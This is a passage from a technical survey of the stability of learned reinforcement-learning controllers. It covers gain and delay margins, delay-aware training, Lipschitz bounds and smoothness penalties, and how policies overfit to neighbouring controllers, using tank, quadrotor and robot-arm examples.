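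In the harsher vehicle test, three of the four learned controllers had margins below 6 dB, but all four stayed stable and LQI did not. Agyei and colleagues see their stability as an advantage of learning, since the policies had no special protection against actuator limits. But LQI had no anti-windup, and adding it was enough to rescue a simple controller in Sarhadi's earlier test on the same type of vehicle. Sarhadi's DDPG policy for that vehicle tolerated gain errors very well in a similar harsh test, while the DDPG policy in the later comparison had a margin of only 2.80 dB. Margins may therefore vary a good deal between training runs and settings of the same algorithm.

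Agyei and colleagues define the gain margin in decibels but report their reactor results without a unit. The learned controllers' values of 1.83 to 2.51 fall well short of the usual requirement if they are in decibels, but if they are plain factors, they equal 5.2 to 8.0 dB and two of the four pass. Both margins also come from formulas for linear loops, and the paper doesn't explain how they apply to a neural policy. This matters most for TD-MPC2, which has no simple slope to compute because it finds each action by searching over possible sequences. An injection test would settle both questions.

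The fourth plant was a real 27-gram quadrotor. All five controllers flew it through a series of height changes, and Agyei and colleagues conclude that policies trained in simulation have sufficient robustness margins. The flights show that each controller had some margin under those conditions, but they did not measure how much, because the researchers did not increase gain or delay to the point where a controller failed. Every controller in the comparison ran alone on its plant, as did the autopilot and the pendulum controllers.

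### How many runs a claim needs

Disturbances, noise and starting states vary, so a single stable run is weak evidence. If a loop fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the engineer needs 299 runs without a failure, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. If one of them fails, the total rises to 473. Claiming a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 runs without a failure.

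By this arithmetic, 25 runs without a failure support a claim that the pendulum controllers fail less than about 11% of the time. Even that bound is optimistic, because the 25 runs came from only five controllers and are not fully independent.

To test a margin this way, the engineer does 299 runs at double the normal gain, 299 at half the gain, and 299 with the required extra delay. A separate claim for each combination of operating point, signal size and neighbour setting needs its own set of runs. Five operating points, three signal sizes and three neighbour settings make 45 conditions, or 13,455 runs for each change in gain or delay. With five-second runs, each change takes about 19 hours to test, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical on a real plant.

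The engineer could instead draw the conditions at random and do 299 runs in total, but the claim would cover only the average over those draws. A combination that makes up 0.5% of the draws could fail every time without raising the overall failure rate above 1%, and 299 runs would miss it about 22% of the time. A proof of stability can cover every case in a stated set, but it relies on a model of the plant.

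A run also has to be long enough to show whether an oscillation is growing or shrinking. On the tank with three pumps, a disturbance takes more than ten seconds to halve, so a five-second run with a noisy sensor may be too short. In the pendulum study, some controllers passed the five-second test and then failed in longer simulations, and repeating the short test 299 times would not have revealed those failures.

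## Training and testing for delay in sensing and actuation

An injection test adds delay until the loop stops settling, but every real loop already contains some delay. A sensor takes time to produce a reading, a network to carry it, the policy to calculate an action (inference), and the actuator to respond. In a single loop, the location of the delay does not affect stability, because the phase lag depends only on the total delay.

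In a loop with a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second, 40 milliseconds of delay reduces the phase margin by 0.4 radians, or 23°. A policy that runs 50 times a second also holds each action for 20 milliseconds, so the action in force is on average 10 milliseconds old, which reduces the margin by about 6° more. If an engineer designed this loop for a phase margin of 45° without modeling either effect, about 16° would remain, enough for 29 milliseconds of further delay.

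### What a delayed observation leaves out

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the current observation contains everything that affects what the plant does next, apart from random disturbances. Delay violates this assumption, which is called the Markov property. Suppose the tank's policy reads a level 10 centimetres below target, and the reading is half a second old. The policy should slow the pump if it has been running at full flow since the reading was taken, but start it if it has been idle. A policy that receives only the level has to choose the same action in both cases.

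What the policy lacks is a record of the commands it has issued whose effects have not yet appeared in the readings. Let s(t) be the plant's state and a(t) the policy's action at step t. If readings arrive o steps late and actions take effect c steps late, the total delay is d = o + c, and the augmented state is

z(t) = (s(t − o), a(t − d), a(t − d + 1), …, a(t − 1)).

The latest reading and the last d commands, combined in the vector z(t), determine the state in which a(t) will take effect, except for disturbances that arrive in the meantime. With z(t) as the state, the process is Markov again, so a standard algorithm can train on it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) gives a longer vector that includes the current state s(t), which a policy with a delayed sensor does not have.

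If the plant has n state variables and m actuators, and the delay lasts d control steps, the augmented state has n + dm numbers, so it grows linearly with the delay. At 50 actions a second, a 40-millisecond delay adds only two past commands per actuator. For a seven-joint arm that receives 250 commands a second, a 290-millisecond delay adds 73 commands per joint, or 511 numbers. The range of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of past commands, so training needs far more data to cover it. If the delay varies, the command history has to be long enough for the longest delay, and the policy also needs to know how old each reading is.

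### Memory, prediction and randomized delay

A recurrent policy replaces the explicit record with a learned memory. At each step, the network combines its previous internal state with the new observation and the last action. The designer does not have to choose a record length, but the training episodes must contain delays like those in service and be long enough for the network to learn what to remember. Alves Neto adds that recurrent policies take more memory and computation to train, and that training can be sensitive to where the algorithm cuts the sequences.

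Predictors use a model of the plant to estimate its present state from the old reading and the commands since then. O. J. M. Smith published the classic version in 1957. It needs an accurate model and a known delay. On the tank, the predictor takes the old level and adds the water that the pump was commanded to deliver in the last half second. With a perfect model, the delay drops out of the loop, and any proportional gain k is stable.

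But each controller's predictor counts only its own water. With n identical pumps, a disturbance to the level grows or decays at rates s that satisfy

s + k + (n − 1)k·e^(−0.5s) = 0.

The delayed term vanishes when n = 1 and returns when a second pump is added. With k = 1, four pumps with predictors are stable, but four without them were not. A fifth pump makes the tank unstable even with predictors. A designer who tests one pump alone might raise k to 4, which would be unstable without the predictor. That pump has a gain margin of 2.5 by itself, but adding a third such pump to the tank starts a growing oscillation.

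Domain randomization trains a policy in a simulator that draws new parameters for each episode, which can include the delay. Suppose the simulator draws delays between 0.3 and 0.8 seconds for the tank. A proportional policy without memory then needs a gain below 1.96 to be stable at the longest delay, whereas a fixed delay of 0.5 seconds would allow gains up to 3.14. A policy with memory can respond more strongly when the delay is short, because it can estimate the delay from how long its commands take to affect the readings. The training range must include the delays that occur in service, but a very wide range makes the policy sluggish.

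Training with the augmented state can find the policy with the highest reward for one delay, but that policy may have almost no margin, as Doyle's plant showed. Randomizing the delay penalizes policies that fail when the delay changes. Combining the two methods makes sense, but it does not prove that the system is stable. Alves Neto rates all the approaches described here as offering no safety guarantees, and notes that most of the evidence for delay-aware training is empirical.

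### A quadrotor that lands on its wheels

In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition*, Mandralis, Murray and Gharib (2025) trained a policy for a 5.5-kilogram quadrotor that tilts its rotors in flight and lands on its wheels. At a tilt of 60°, the rotors need full power just to hold the robot up, so they have none left to correct its motion. In simulation, the researchers delayed the observations by one 20-millisecond time step to represent communication between the onboard computers. They also made each rotor's speed lag its command with a nominal time constant of 0.15 seconds, varied between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds across episodes. They report that the policy could not transfer to the real robot unless training included both the delay and the motor lag.

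The paper gives no success rates for policies trained with only one of the two effects, so their relative importance is unclear. The motor lag is probably at least as important as the delay, because at a crossover of 10 radians per second it would add 56° of phase lag, while the 20-millisecond delay would add 11°. The policy's inputs also suggest this. One set of past commands would cover the delay, but the policy received the last ten sets, which make up 50 of its 69 input numbers. It did not receive the rotor speeds, and the longer record of commands would let it estimate them.

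On the real robot, the policy landed at 0.5 metres per second, compared with 1.0 for a model predictive controller, which repeatedly optimizes its next actions using a model of the robot. But the policy let the robot's roll angle oscillate more, which Mandralis and colleagues attribute to inaccurate estimates of the latency and the motor time constant. The model predictive controller transferred to the real robot without modelling either. In simulated tests with weakened thrusters, however, it failed to recover from almost every push, while the learned policy recovered from many. The hardware comparison rests on two representative flights, and the researchers did not measure how much more delay either controller could tolerate.

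### A robot arm that follows another over a network

Deng and Yang (2026), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays*, studied much longer delays that changed from moment to moment. In their system, a follower arm copies a leader arm whose position arrives over a network. A recurrent neural network is trained to predict the leader's present position, a conventional controller tracks the prediction, and a learned policy adds a small correction to the joint torques. In simulation, they compared this system with a proportional-derivative (PD) controller that used the late positions directly, and with PMDC, an earlier method that combines a simpler learned predictor with learned gains. The table gives the mean distance between the two arms' end points.

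| Total delay | PD | PMDC | Recurrent predictor and learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–210 ms | 24.0 cm | 9.9 cm | 3.6 cm |
| 250–290 ms | 61.8 cm | 11.9 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 90–290 ms | 67.1 cm | 10.0 cm | 3.7 cm |

The PD controller's error nearly tripled when the delay range widened from 170–210 to 90–290 milliseconds, although the average stayed at 190 milliseconds. This happened because its derivative term turned jumps in the delayed signal into sharp commands. The errors of both learned methods changed by only 1 millimetre. Deng and Yang describe PMDC as degrading significantly under the widest variation, but their figures do not support this.

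They then ran their method, but not the other two, on real arms with delays of 90–290 milliseconds. They did not retrain it, and the mean error rose from 3.7 to 4.5 centimetres.

The study tests prediction more than stability. The leader followed a preset path and did not react to the follower, so the network delay between them was outside the feedback loop and did not reduce its stability margin. Only the constant 50-millisecond delays between the policy and the follower arm reduced it. If a human operator felt the follower's contact forces and responded to them, the network delay would enter the loop too. A smooth, repeating path is also easier to predict than a person's hand movements.

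### Policies that are slow to compute

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) gives inference times of about 100 milliseconds for one widely used model on a consumer graphics card, and over 300 milliseconds for some others. At a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second, these delays would add about 57° and over 172° of phase lag, so a fast feedback loop cannot run through such a network. The usual workaround is to have the model output a sequence of actions, which the robot executes while the model computes the next sequence, but the robot then acts on an old observation.

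Zhu and colleagues left the large model unchanged and trained a small policy to steer its output. The small policy receives an augmented state made up of the observation from the start of inference, the actions the robot will execute during inference, and a newer observation taken partway through. On their two-armed robot, the newer observation cut the age of the latest information from about 167 to 117 milliseconds. Success on three handling tasks rose from around 40% to nearly 100% in 100 to 125 training episodes. Without the extra inputs, the same training struggled to reach 80% on two of the tasks in as many episodes. In most of the hardware tests, adding only the upcoming actions to the input gave nearly the full benefit.

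In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) had the small policy add a bounded correction, based on the newest observation, when the large model finishes a sequence. They tested this on four tasks with moving objects, such as balancing a ball on a plate, with delays of 67 milliseconds on one task and about 167 on the others. Average success rose from 12.5 to 29 out of 30 trials after at most ten minutes of training on the robot. The closest alternative, which combined reinforcement learning with overlapping inference but had no fast correction, reached 25, so the fast correction accounts for only part of the gain.

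In both designs, part of the control signal avoids the longest delay, much like a fast inner loop inside a slow outer one. Both studies report success rates, but a policy with a high success rate can still have a small delay margin. No other controller in either study's hardware tasks reacted to the robot. In one of Dong and colleagues' tasks, a second arm handed over an object, but it moved at random.

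### The limit for unstable plants

If a plant is stable, or accumulates like the tank, a policy can compensate for delay by responding more weakly. On the tank, halving the gain doubles the total delay at which the loop becomes unstable. This doesn't work on an unstable plant, which diverges if the response is too weak. If the plant has an unstable pole p, a small deviation grows by a factor of e^(pT) during a delay of T seconds, before any correction can arrive.

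The same factor limits every linear controller. The complementary sensitivity is H = L/(1 + L), where L is the loop's response, and its size at each frequency is the factor by which the loop passes sensor noise on to the plant's output. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that the peak of H over all frequencies is at least exp(pT), in three steps:

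- At the complex frequency s = p, the plant's response is infinite, so H equals 1.
- H contains the delay as a factor e^(−sT). Dividing it out leaves a function whose value at p is exp(pT). The division changes only the phase at real frequencies, so the peak stays the same.
- A stable function is never larger at p than its peak over real frequencies.

The peak also limits the margin. A loop is certain to stay stable only if the relative error in the plant's modelled response is smaller than 1 divided by the peak, and so smaller than exp(−pT). If pT = 1, the guaranteed tolerance is at most 37%, whatever the controller.

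Leong and Doyle apply this to a person balancing a stick on one hand, with a typical reaction delay of 0.3 seconds. By their formula, a stick about 1.5 metres long has p = 3.2 per second, so the peak is at least 2.6. For a stick a quarter as long, p doubles and the minimum peak is 6.7. In their model, looking anywhere in the top third of the stick does not raise the minimum peak, but looking lower does. On the long stick, the top third starts 1 metre above the hand, and looking 10 centimetres below that point nearly doubles the minimum peak, to about 5. The hidden part of the cart-pole in Xu and colleagues' experiment had the same kind of effect, so a camera that is slow and also sees too little of the pole makes the problem worse in both ways.

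The limit still largely applies to neural networks, even though they are not linear controllers. Xu and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Khargonekar and Poolla that gives analogous bounds for nonlinear, time-varying controllers on linear plants, and a pole close to upright is nearly linear. Training can bring a policy closer to the limit and can move the peak to a different frequency, but it cannot lower the minimum. Pushing H down over one range of frequencies tends to raise it elsewhere, which control engineers call the waterbed effect. Only a shorter delay or a different plant can lower the minimum. A smaller network or a faster sensor would shorten the delay. Mandralis and colleagues suggest running their policy on the flight controller itself, which would remove the time spent sending data between computers.

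The limit can also go unnoticed in simulation. If the simulated sensors are noiseless and the plant model is exact, a high peak does not reduce the reward, so training does not teach the policy to avoid one.

### Delay in the neighbours

The plant that a policy controls includes the delays of neighbouring controllers. Suppose a policy that behaves like a gain of 1 acts on the tank alongside a pump with a gain of 2, both with a delay of half a second. The tank is stable. If the pump's delay grows by 37 milliseconds, perhaps because its readings take a longer route through the network, the tank starts to oscillate even though the policy has not changed. Controllers that damp power swings across a wide grid are vulnerable in the same way because they depend on measurements from distant sites.

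Neighbouring controllers can also make a stable plant unstable, and the exp(pT) limit then applies. The four pumps of the first section create an oscillation that grows at a rate of 0.35 per second. A learned fifth controller with half a second of delay could in principle damp it, but its peak H would be at least 1.19. This limit is mild, but it rises with the neighbours' gain and delay and with the policy's delay.

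Augmenting the state with the policy's past commands is not enough to determine the present state when neighbouring controllers also issue commands. Adding the neighbours' commands would require a network link, which has its own delay, and the input would grow with the number of neighbours. For large groups, Alves Neto recommends training recurrent policies with varied communication timing.

Tests should inject delay into the policy, into each neighbouring controller, and into all of them together. The delay should also vary during some runs, since a loop that is stable at every constant delay in a range can still become unstable when the delay varies within that range.

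Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, came close to such a test with two mobile robots that collect parts from machines on a shared floor. Each robot runs the same learned policy and receives the other's position and velocity over Wi-Fi. The researchers trained the policy at 20 commands a second without modelling delay. They then tested it in simulation with added sensor noise, making ten runs at each of five rates from 10 to 120 commands a second. In the harder of two layouts, the robots sometimes collided at the lower rates but never above 20. This is consistent with the delay from holding each command until the next, which averages 50 milliseconds at 10 commands a second and 4 milliseconds at 120.

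On the real robots, however, 120 commands a second was the worst of the four rates tried in the first layout, although each rate had only one run. The laser scanners delivered about 34 scans a second, so at 120 commands a second the policy issued three or four commands for each scan, and the faster rate did not make the scans more recent.

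## Limiting how sharply the policy responds: Lipschitz bounds and smooth actions

A tank policy that responds more weakly to the level tolerates more delay, and an engineer can weaken the response through the training objective or the network design. Either way, the aim is to limit the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. For a proportional controller this is the gain, and for a neural network it is the steepest slope anywhere in its input range. Without a limit, training often produces very steep policies.

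### Why trained policies jump between extremes

Many trained policies spend most of their time at the limits of their actuators, a behavior called bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, trace this to the reward. In many simulated tasks, the effect of an action is proportional to its size and the reward depends only on the plant's state. The value of an action is then linear in its size, so the best action lies at one end of the range. The optimal policy jumps to the other end wherever the slope changes sign. A penalty on the square of the action generally removes the jumps.

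Seyde and colleagues replaced standard policies with ones that could choose only the smallest or largest action. With four learning algorithms, the restricted policies performed about as well as the standard ones on most tasks.

The learning algorithm can make the problem worse. Many algorithms give the policy an entropy bonus, a reward for acting randomly, so that it keeps exploring. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, trained a simulated walker with 80 muscles and found 89% of its commands within 5% of a limit. When they removed the randomness after training, 84% were still that close, because the average command had itself moved towards or past the limits. In a matched comparison, the share of commands near a limit was 71% with the usual bonus, 30% with no bonus, and 19% when they computed the bonus from the commands after limiting them.

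On the tank, the level never settles under a policy that always runs the pump at full flow in one direction or the other. Each reversal comes half a second late, so the level overshoots the target on each side by the amount full flow moves it in half a second, and the cycle repeats every two seconds. The policy's slope is infinite at the target, where a high loop gain is most harmful, and zero everywhere else.

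This rapid switching, called chattering, can occur without a delay. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) introduces a task in which each action changes the state by the action's value, so the ideal policy has a slope of 1. Standard algorithms learned policies close to an on-off switch, and the actions oscillated. As on the sampled tank without a pump delay, the loop is unstable near the target if the policy's slope there exceeds 2.

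Seyde and colleagues found in simulation that bang-bang policies handled sensor noise, delay and dropped readings about as well as ordinary policies, possibly because a robot's body smooths out abrupt inputs. But the ordinary policies also chose mostly extreme actions, so the comparison provides little evidence about smooth policies.

### Penalties on steep responses

A penalty makes steep responses costly during training but does not rule them out. Mysore and colleagues' method, CAPS, subtracts two terms from the usual objective J:

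J − λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖.

π(s) is the policy's action in state s. The first penalty discourages large changes between consecutive actions. The second compares the action in s_t with the action in s̄_t, a nearby state drawn at random, and so discourages a steep response to small measurement errors. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the strengths of the two penalties.

Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a real quadrotor, training ten policies for each version. They compared these with a conventional PID controller and the best policy from Neuroflight, an earlier project that used elaborate rewards to encourage smoothness. The roughness score weights each frequency in the motor signal by its amplitude.

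| Controller (real flights) | Tracking error (°/s) | Current (A) | Roughness (×10³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| First penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Second penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% larger. With only the first penalty, the signal was about 20 times rougher in flight than in simulation. This suggests that smoothness along simulated trajectories transfers poorly unless training also covers nearby states.

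Filtering the policy's output after training adds phase lag. On the one-pump tank, a filter with a time constant of half a second would reduce the phase margin from 61° to 39°. In a simple task that Mysore and colleagues tested, one filter caused a complete loss of control. They suggest that the network had overfitted to the training dynamics.

Another approach penalizes the policy's slope directly. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, begin with a limit on the slope at every state and action. Since they can't compute the maximum over all of these, they replace it with an average over recorded data, then turn the limit into a penalty with a fixed weight λ:

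J(π) − λ E[‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖²].

The term log π(a|s) is the log-probability of action a in state s. If the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ that is the same in every state, the average penalty at a state is the sum of the squared slopes of μ, divided by σ². The policy can therefore reduce the penalty by acting more randomly as well as by responding more gently. As the randomness shrinks during training, the same λ penalizes the slope more heavily.

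The inputs that the penalty covers matter too. Chen and colleagues' policies read past observations as well as the current one, and action jitter (the third derivative of the actions over time) was more than twice as high when the penalty covered only the current one. Similarly, if a delay-aware policy reads its past commands, the penalty would need to cover those too.

Chen and colleagues ran their policies on four real humanoid robots without retraining. Jitter stayed between 1.1 and 1.7 rad/s³ on smooth, soft and rough ground, but the robots never ran a policy trained without the penalty, so these figures don't show how much the penalty affected jitter. *DAMP* (2026), a training method for humanoid walking, adds the same penalty.

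He and Nakamura (2026) argue in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* that a single limit on a policy's slopes has no clear physical meaning. They instead derive a limit that depends on direction and state from the largest stiffness the robot should have in each direction. Their penalty is zero below the limit and grows with the square of the excess. They report better stability and less oscillation on humanoid robots.

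All of these penalties apply to states at or near those the policy visits in training. A new neighbouring controller can push the plant into other states, where the slope may be much steeper.

### Bounds that hold for every input

The simplest Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs comes from the network's weight matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and common activation functions, such as rectified linear units, never increase the difference between two inputs. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

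Spectral normalization enforces this bound by dividing each matrix by its spectral norm during training, then multiplying by a chosen value. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) apply it to humanoid walking in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They argue that simulators with unrealistically fast actuators let policies rely on abrupt torque changes that real motors can't produce.

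The product of the layers' norms can be far higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave both inputs unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 100.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, gives a tighter bound because it analyses the layers together. For rectified linear units, if a neuron's input changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δφ in the same direction and by no more than Δz. Hence

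Δφ(Δz − Δφ) ≥ 0.

Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁. LipSDP looks for the smallest ρ, and a non-negative weight λᵢ for each neuron, such that for all Δx and Δφ, with Δz = W₀Δx,

‖W₁Δφ‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ λᵢΔφᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δφᵢ) ≤ 0.

The sum is never negative for the real network, so the change in output, W₁Δφ, is at most √ρ times as large as the change in input. The search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve reliably. The inequalities are related to the integral quadratic constraints that engineers use to certify whole control loops.

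Fazlyab and colleagues found that their bounds nearly matched the true constants of networks that classify handwritten digits. For networks with one hidden layer, the calculation took 28 seconds with 1,000 neurons and 12 minutes with 3,000. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP methods as much less scalable than the norm product. Control policies are often small, however. The policy for He and colleagues' walker has two layers of 512 neurons. Checking a finished policy of that size should be practical, but repeating the calculation at every training step would be slow.

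Other designs build the limit into the network. If A is a square matrix with Aᵀ = −A, the matrix (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ never changes the length of a vector. Training can adjust A freely. A network made of such layers, with its output multiplied by a constant c, has a Lipschitz constant of at most c. Some of these networks use activations such as GroupSort, which sorts its inputs instead of setting negative ones to zero. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) extends LipSDP to these activations, which the original version could not handle.

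*LipsNet* instead divides the network's output by its local slope and multiplies it by a permitted Lipschitz constant. With rectified linear units, the slope jumps between linear regions, so the rescaled output can jump too. The Lipschitz bound therefore holds inside each region but not necessarily across a boundary.

### How much slope the tank allows

For a neural policy, the tank's linear limit on the total slope, 3.14 per second, applies only near the target.

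The circle criterion is a classical stability test that covers nonlinear responses, even time-varying ones. It requires the policy to always oppose the error, with a response of at most β times the error. The loop is stable if the real part of the plant's frequency response stays above −1/β. For the tank, this real part is −sin(0.5ω)/ω at frequency ω, which approaches its lowest value, −0.5, as the frequency falls to zero. The criterion therefore certifies every β below 2. Policies with slopes between 2 and 3.14 may also be stable, but this test can't prove it.

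A neighbouring controller with a slope of 1.5 uses up part of either limit:

| Other controller on the tank | Policy's limit, linear test | Policy's limit, circle criterion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.14 | 2 |
| Anything up to a slope of 1.5 | 1.64 | 0.5 |
| Linear, with a slope of exactly 1.5 | 1.64 | about 1.4 |

The last row treats the neighbour as part of the plant before applying the criterion. Knowing exactly how the neighbour behaves nearly triples the slope that the criterion allows. But if the policy uses that full slope and an operator then raises the neighbour's slope to 2, the total slope is 3.4 and the tank becomes unstable.

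### Why a Lipschitz bound is not a margin

A Lipschitz bound limits the size of a policy's response but not its direction. A policy with a slope of only 0.1 makes the tank diverge if it adds water when the level is high. The circle criterion gave a useful answer because it also assumed that the policy opposes the error. The small-gain theorem doesn't need that assumption, but it requires a plant with bounded gain, and the tank's gain grows without limit as the frequency approaches zero.

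The bound also does not account for phase or delay. A policy that responds with a slope of 1 to the latest reading has a gain margin of 3.14 on the tank. If it responded to the reading from one second earlier, its Lipschitz constant would be the same, but the total delay would rise to 1.5 seconds and the gain margin would fall to 1.05.

Lowering a policy's Lipschitz constant can even reduce the stability margin. On Doyle's plant, a controller with a derivative gain of 4 tolerated large changes in gain. A policy that reads the position 50 times a second can approximate the derivative term by multiplying the difference between its last two readings by 200. This makes its output change very steeply with each reading, so a tight Lipschitz bound would rule it out.

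The physical slope that a given Lipschitz constant allows depends on how the signals are scaled. Training software usually divides each measurement by its typical variation. Suppose the level typically varies by 5 centimetres and an output of 1 means full flow, which raises the level by 20 centimetres a second. A Lipschitz constant of 1 then allows a physical slope of 20/5 = 4 per second, which is above the tank's stability limit.

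Other controllers in the loop can also rescale the policy's output. Chen and colleagues' policies set target angles for the joints, and conventional controllers convert these into torques. If an engineer doubled the gains of those controllers, the policy's response to a given change in measurement would produce twice as much torque, although its Lipschitz constant would be unchanged.

A loose bound on the slope can prevent an engineer from certifying a policy that has a large stability margin. A policy whose steepest slope is 0.3 has a gain margin above 10 on the tank, but if the bound is ten times too high, at 3, the circle criterion can't certify the policy. To bring the bound below 2, training would have to push the true slope below 0.2. After a sudden disturbance, the error would then take about 3.6 seconds to halve, including the half-second delay, instead of 1 second at a slope of 1.

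Smoothness scores can also miss an instability because they give most weight to high frequencies, while the oscillation that four pumps cause on the tank is slow, with a period of about two seconds. None of the smoothing studies above reports gain or delay margins.

### What smoothness costs

Chen and colleagues varied the weight of their gradient penalty and measured the effect in simulation:

| Penalty weight λ | Action jitter (rad/s³) | Task return |
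|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.19 | 28.87 |
| 0.001 | 3.69 | 26.32 |
| 0.002 | 3.21 | 26.03 |
| 0.005 | 2.10 | 23.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 16.11 |

The smallest penalty removed more than 90% of the jitter and reduced the return by 9%. The largest penalty reduced the return by 44%, because the robots became sluggish. At the penalty weight Chen and colleagues chose, 0.002, the return was close to that of a policy trained with conventional smoothness rewards (26.56).

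Penalties can also interfere with exploration. In Seyde and colleagues' tests with rare rewards, ordinary policies trained with a penalty on large actions learned to do almost nothing and never solved the tasks. When rewards were frequent, such penalties made the actions smoother but improved robustness to disturbances only slightly.

A gentle policy also corrects steady disturbances less completely. If a leak lowers the tank's level by 1 centimetre per second, a proportional policy with a slope of 1 settles 1 centimetre below target, and one with a slope of 0.5 settles 2 centimetres below. If the plant is unstable, too low a limit on the slope prevents the policy from stabilizing it.

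## Training with neighbouring controllers that vary and react

A policy that responds gently leaves some stability margin for other controllers, but it can still be poorly matched to them. Training fits the policy to the neighbouring controller in the simulator. If the real neighbour has different settings, or reacts when the simulated one did not, the policy can become unstable.

### A policy that fits one neighbour

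A plant with a one-line model is enough to show this. Let x be the plant's distance from its target, and let two controllers act on it at each step:

x(next) = x + u + n.

In the shared tank without its pump delay, u is the policy's action and n is the neighbour's. If the simulated neighbour follows the fixed rule n = −0.5x and the reward is −x², the best policy is u = −0.5x, because the two actions together remove the whole error x in one step.

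Later, an operator retunes the neighbour to n = −1.6x. The neighbour is still stable by itself, since it multiplies x by −0.6 at each step. The policy is also stable by itself, since it halves x at each step. Together they multiply x by 1 − 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1, so the state changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude by 10%, doubling about every seven steps. Both controllers would pass a test that ran them one at a time.

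If u = −kx and n = −cx, the pair is stable when k + c lies between 0 and 2. Training for reward sets k to 1 − c, whatever c the simulator uses. If the simulated neighbour has c = 1.1, which slightly overcorrects, the policy that earns the most reward in the simulator is u = +0.1x, a push away from the target. If the neighbour then switches off, this policy makes the error grow by 10% per step.

Domain randomization can reduce this overfitting by drawing a new neighbour for each episode. Venkataraman and Seiler's random factor scaled the policy's own action instead. If c varies evenly between 0 and 1.6, the fixed gain with the lowest average sum of squared errors is k = 0.2, and the error shrinks by at least 20% per step for every c in the range. With the original neighbour, this policy leaves 30% of the error after each step, and its total squared error is 10% higher than the specialised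 policy's. That increase is small, but it grows quickly as the range widens. If c can reach 1.9, the best gain is 0.05, and the error takes about 14 steps to halve at either end of the range. If c can reach 2, no fixed gain makes the error shrink for every c in the range.

A policy with memory can do better because it can calculate the neighbour's last action as x(next) − x − u, infer c, and set its own gain to 1 − c from the second step on.

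### Swapping partners after training

Overfitting is harder to spot when both controllers learn, because they adjust to each other. On the one-line plant, every pair with k + c = 1 earns the maximum reward. Suppose one training run ends with gains of 0.9 and 0.1, and another with −0.2 and 1.2. Cross-play tests a policy with partners from other runs. The table gives the factor that multiplies x at each step.

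| | Second controller from run A (0.1) | Second controller from run B (1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| First controller from run A (0.9) | 0 | −1.1 |
| First controller from run B (−0.2) | 1.1 | 0 |

Each pair is perfect with the partner it trained with, and both mixed pairs diverge.

A small penalty on the size of each action would remove the problem here. Equal gains of 0.5 would then be the solution with the smallest penalty, so both runs would end near them and the mixed pairs would work. How much a policy overfits should therefore depend on how many equally good solutions the task allows.

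Published cross-play results broadly fit this. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu et al., 2026) tests several training methods on four simulated two-player games. In the rendezvous game, two agents earn a reward only if they meet at the same one of four landmarks. In Overcooked, two cooks must divide the work of making and serving soup. In the other two games, the agents collect food or hunt prey. The basic method, self-play, trains four policies, each with copies of itself, and then trains a new agent with these four as its partners. The paper's own method has a language model describe distinct styles of play, write each one as a short program, and revise the program until it plays as described. The new agent then trains with those programs. The researchers tested every agent with four hand-written partners per game that it had not trained with.

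| Game | Self-play, training partners | Self-play, unseen partners | PopGen, training partners | PopGen, unseen partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous | 1.60 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| Food collection | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Hunting | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.71 | 1.59 |
| Overcooked | 134 | 63 | 212 | 121 |

The self-play agents lost the most in rendezvous and Overcooked, where partners can settle on incompatible habits. They lost nothing in food collection. Separate training runs produced little variety. In rendezvous, four self-play policies covered only 2.8 of the four landmarks on average, and in one run all four chose the same landmark.

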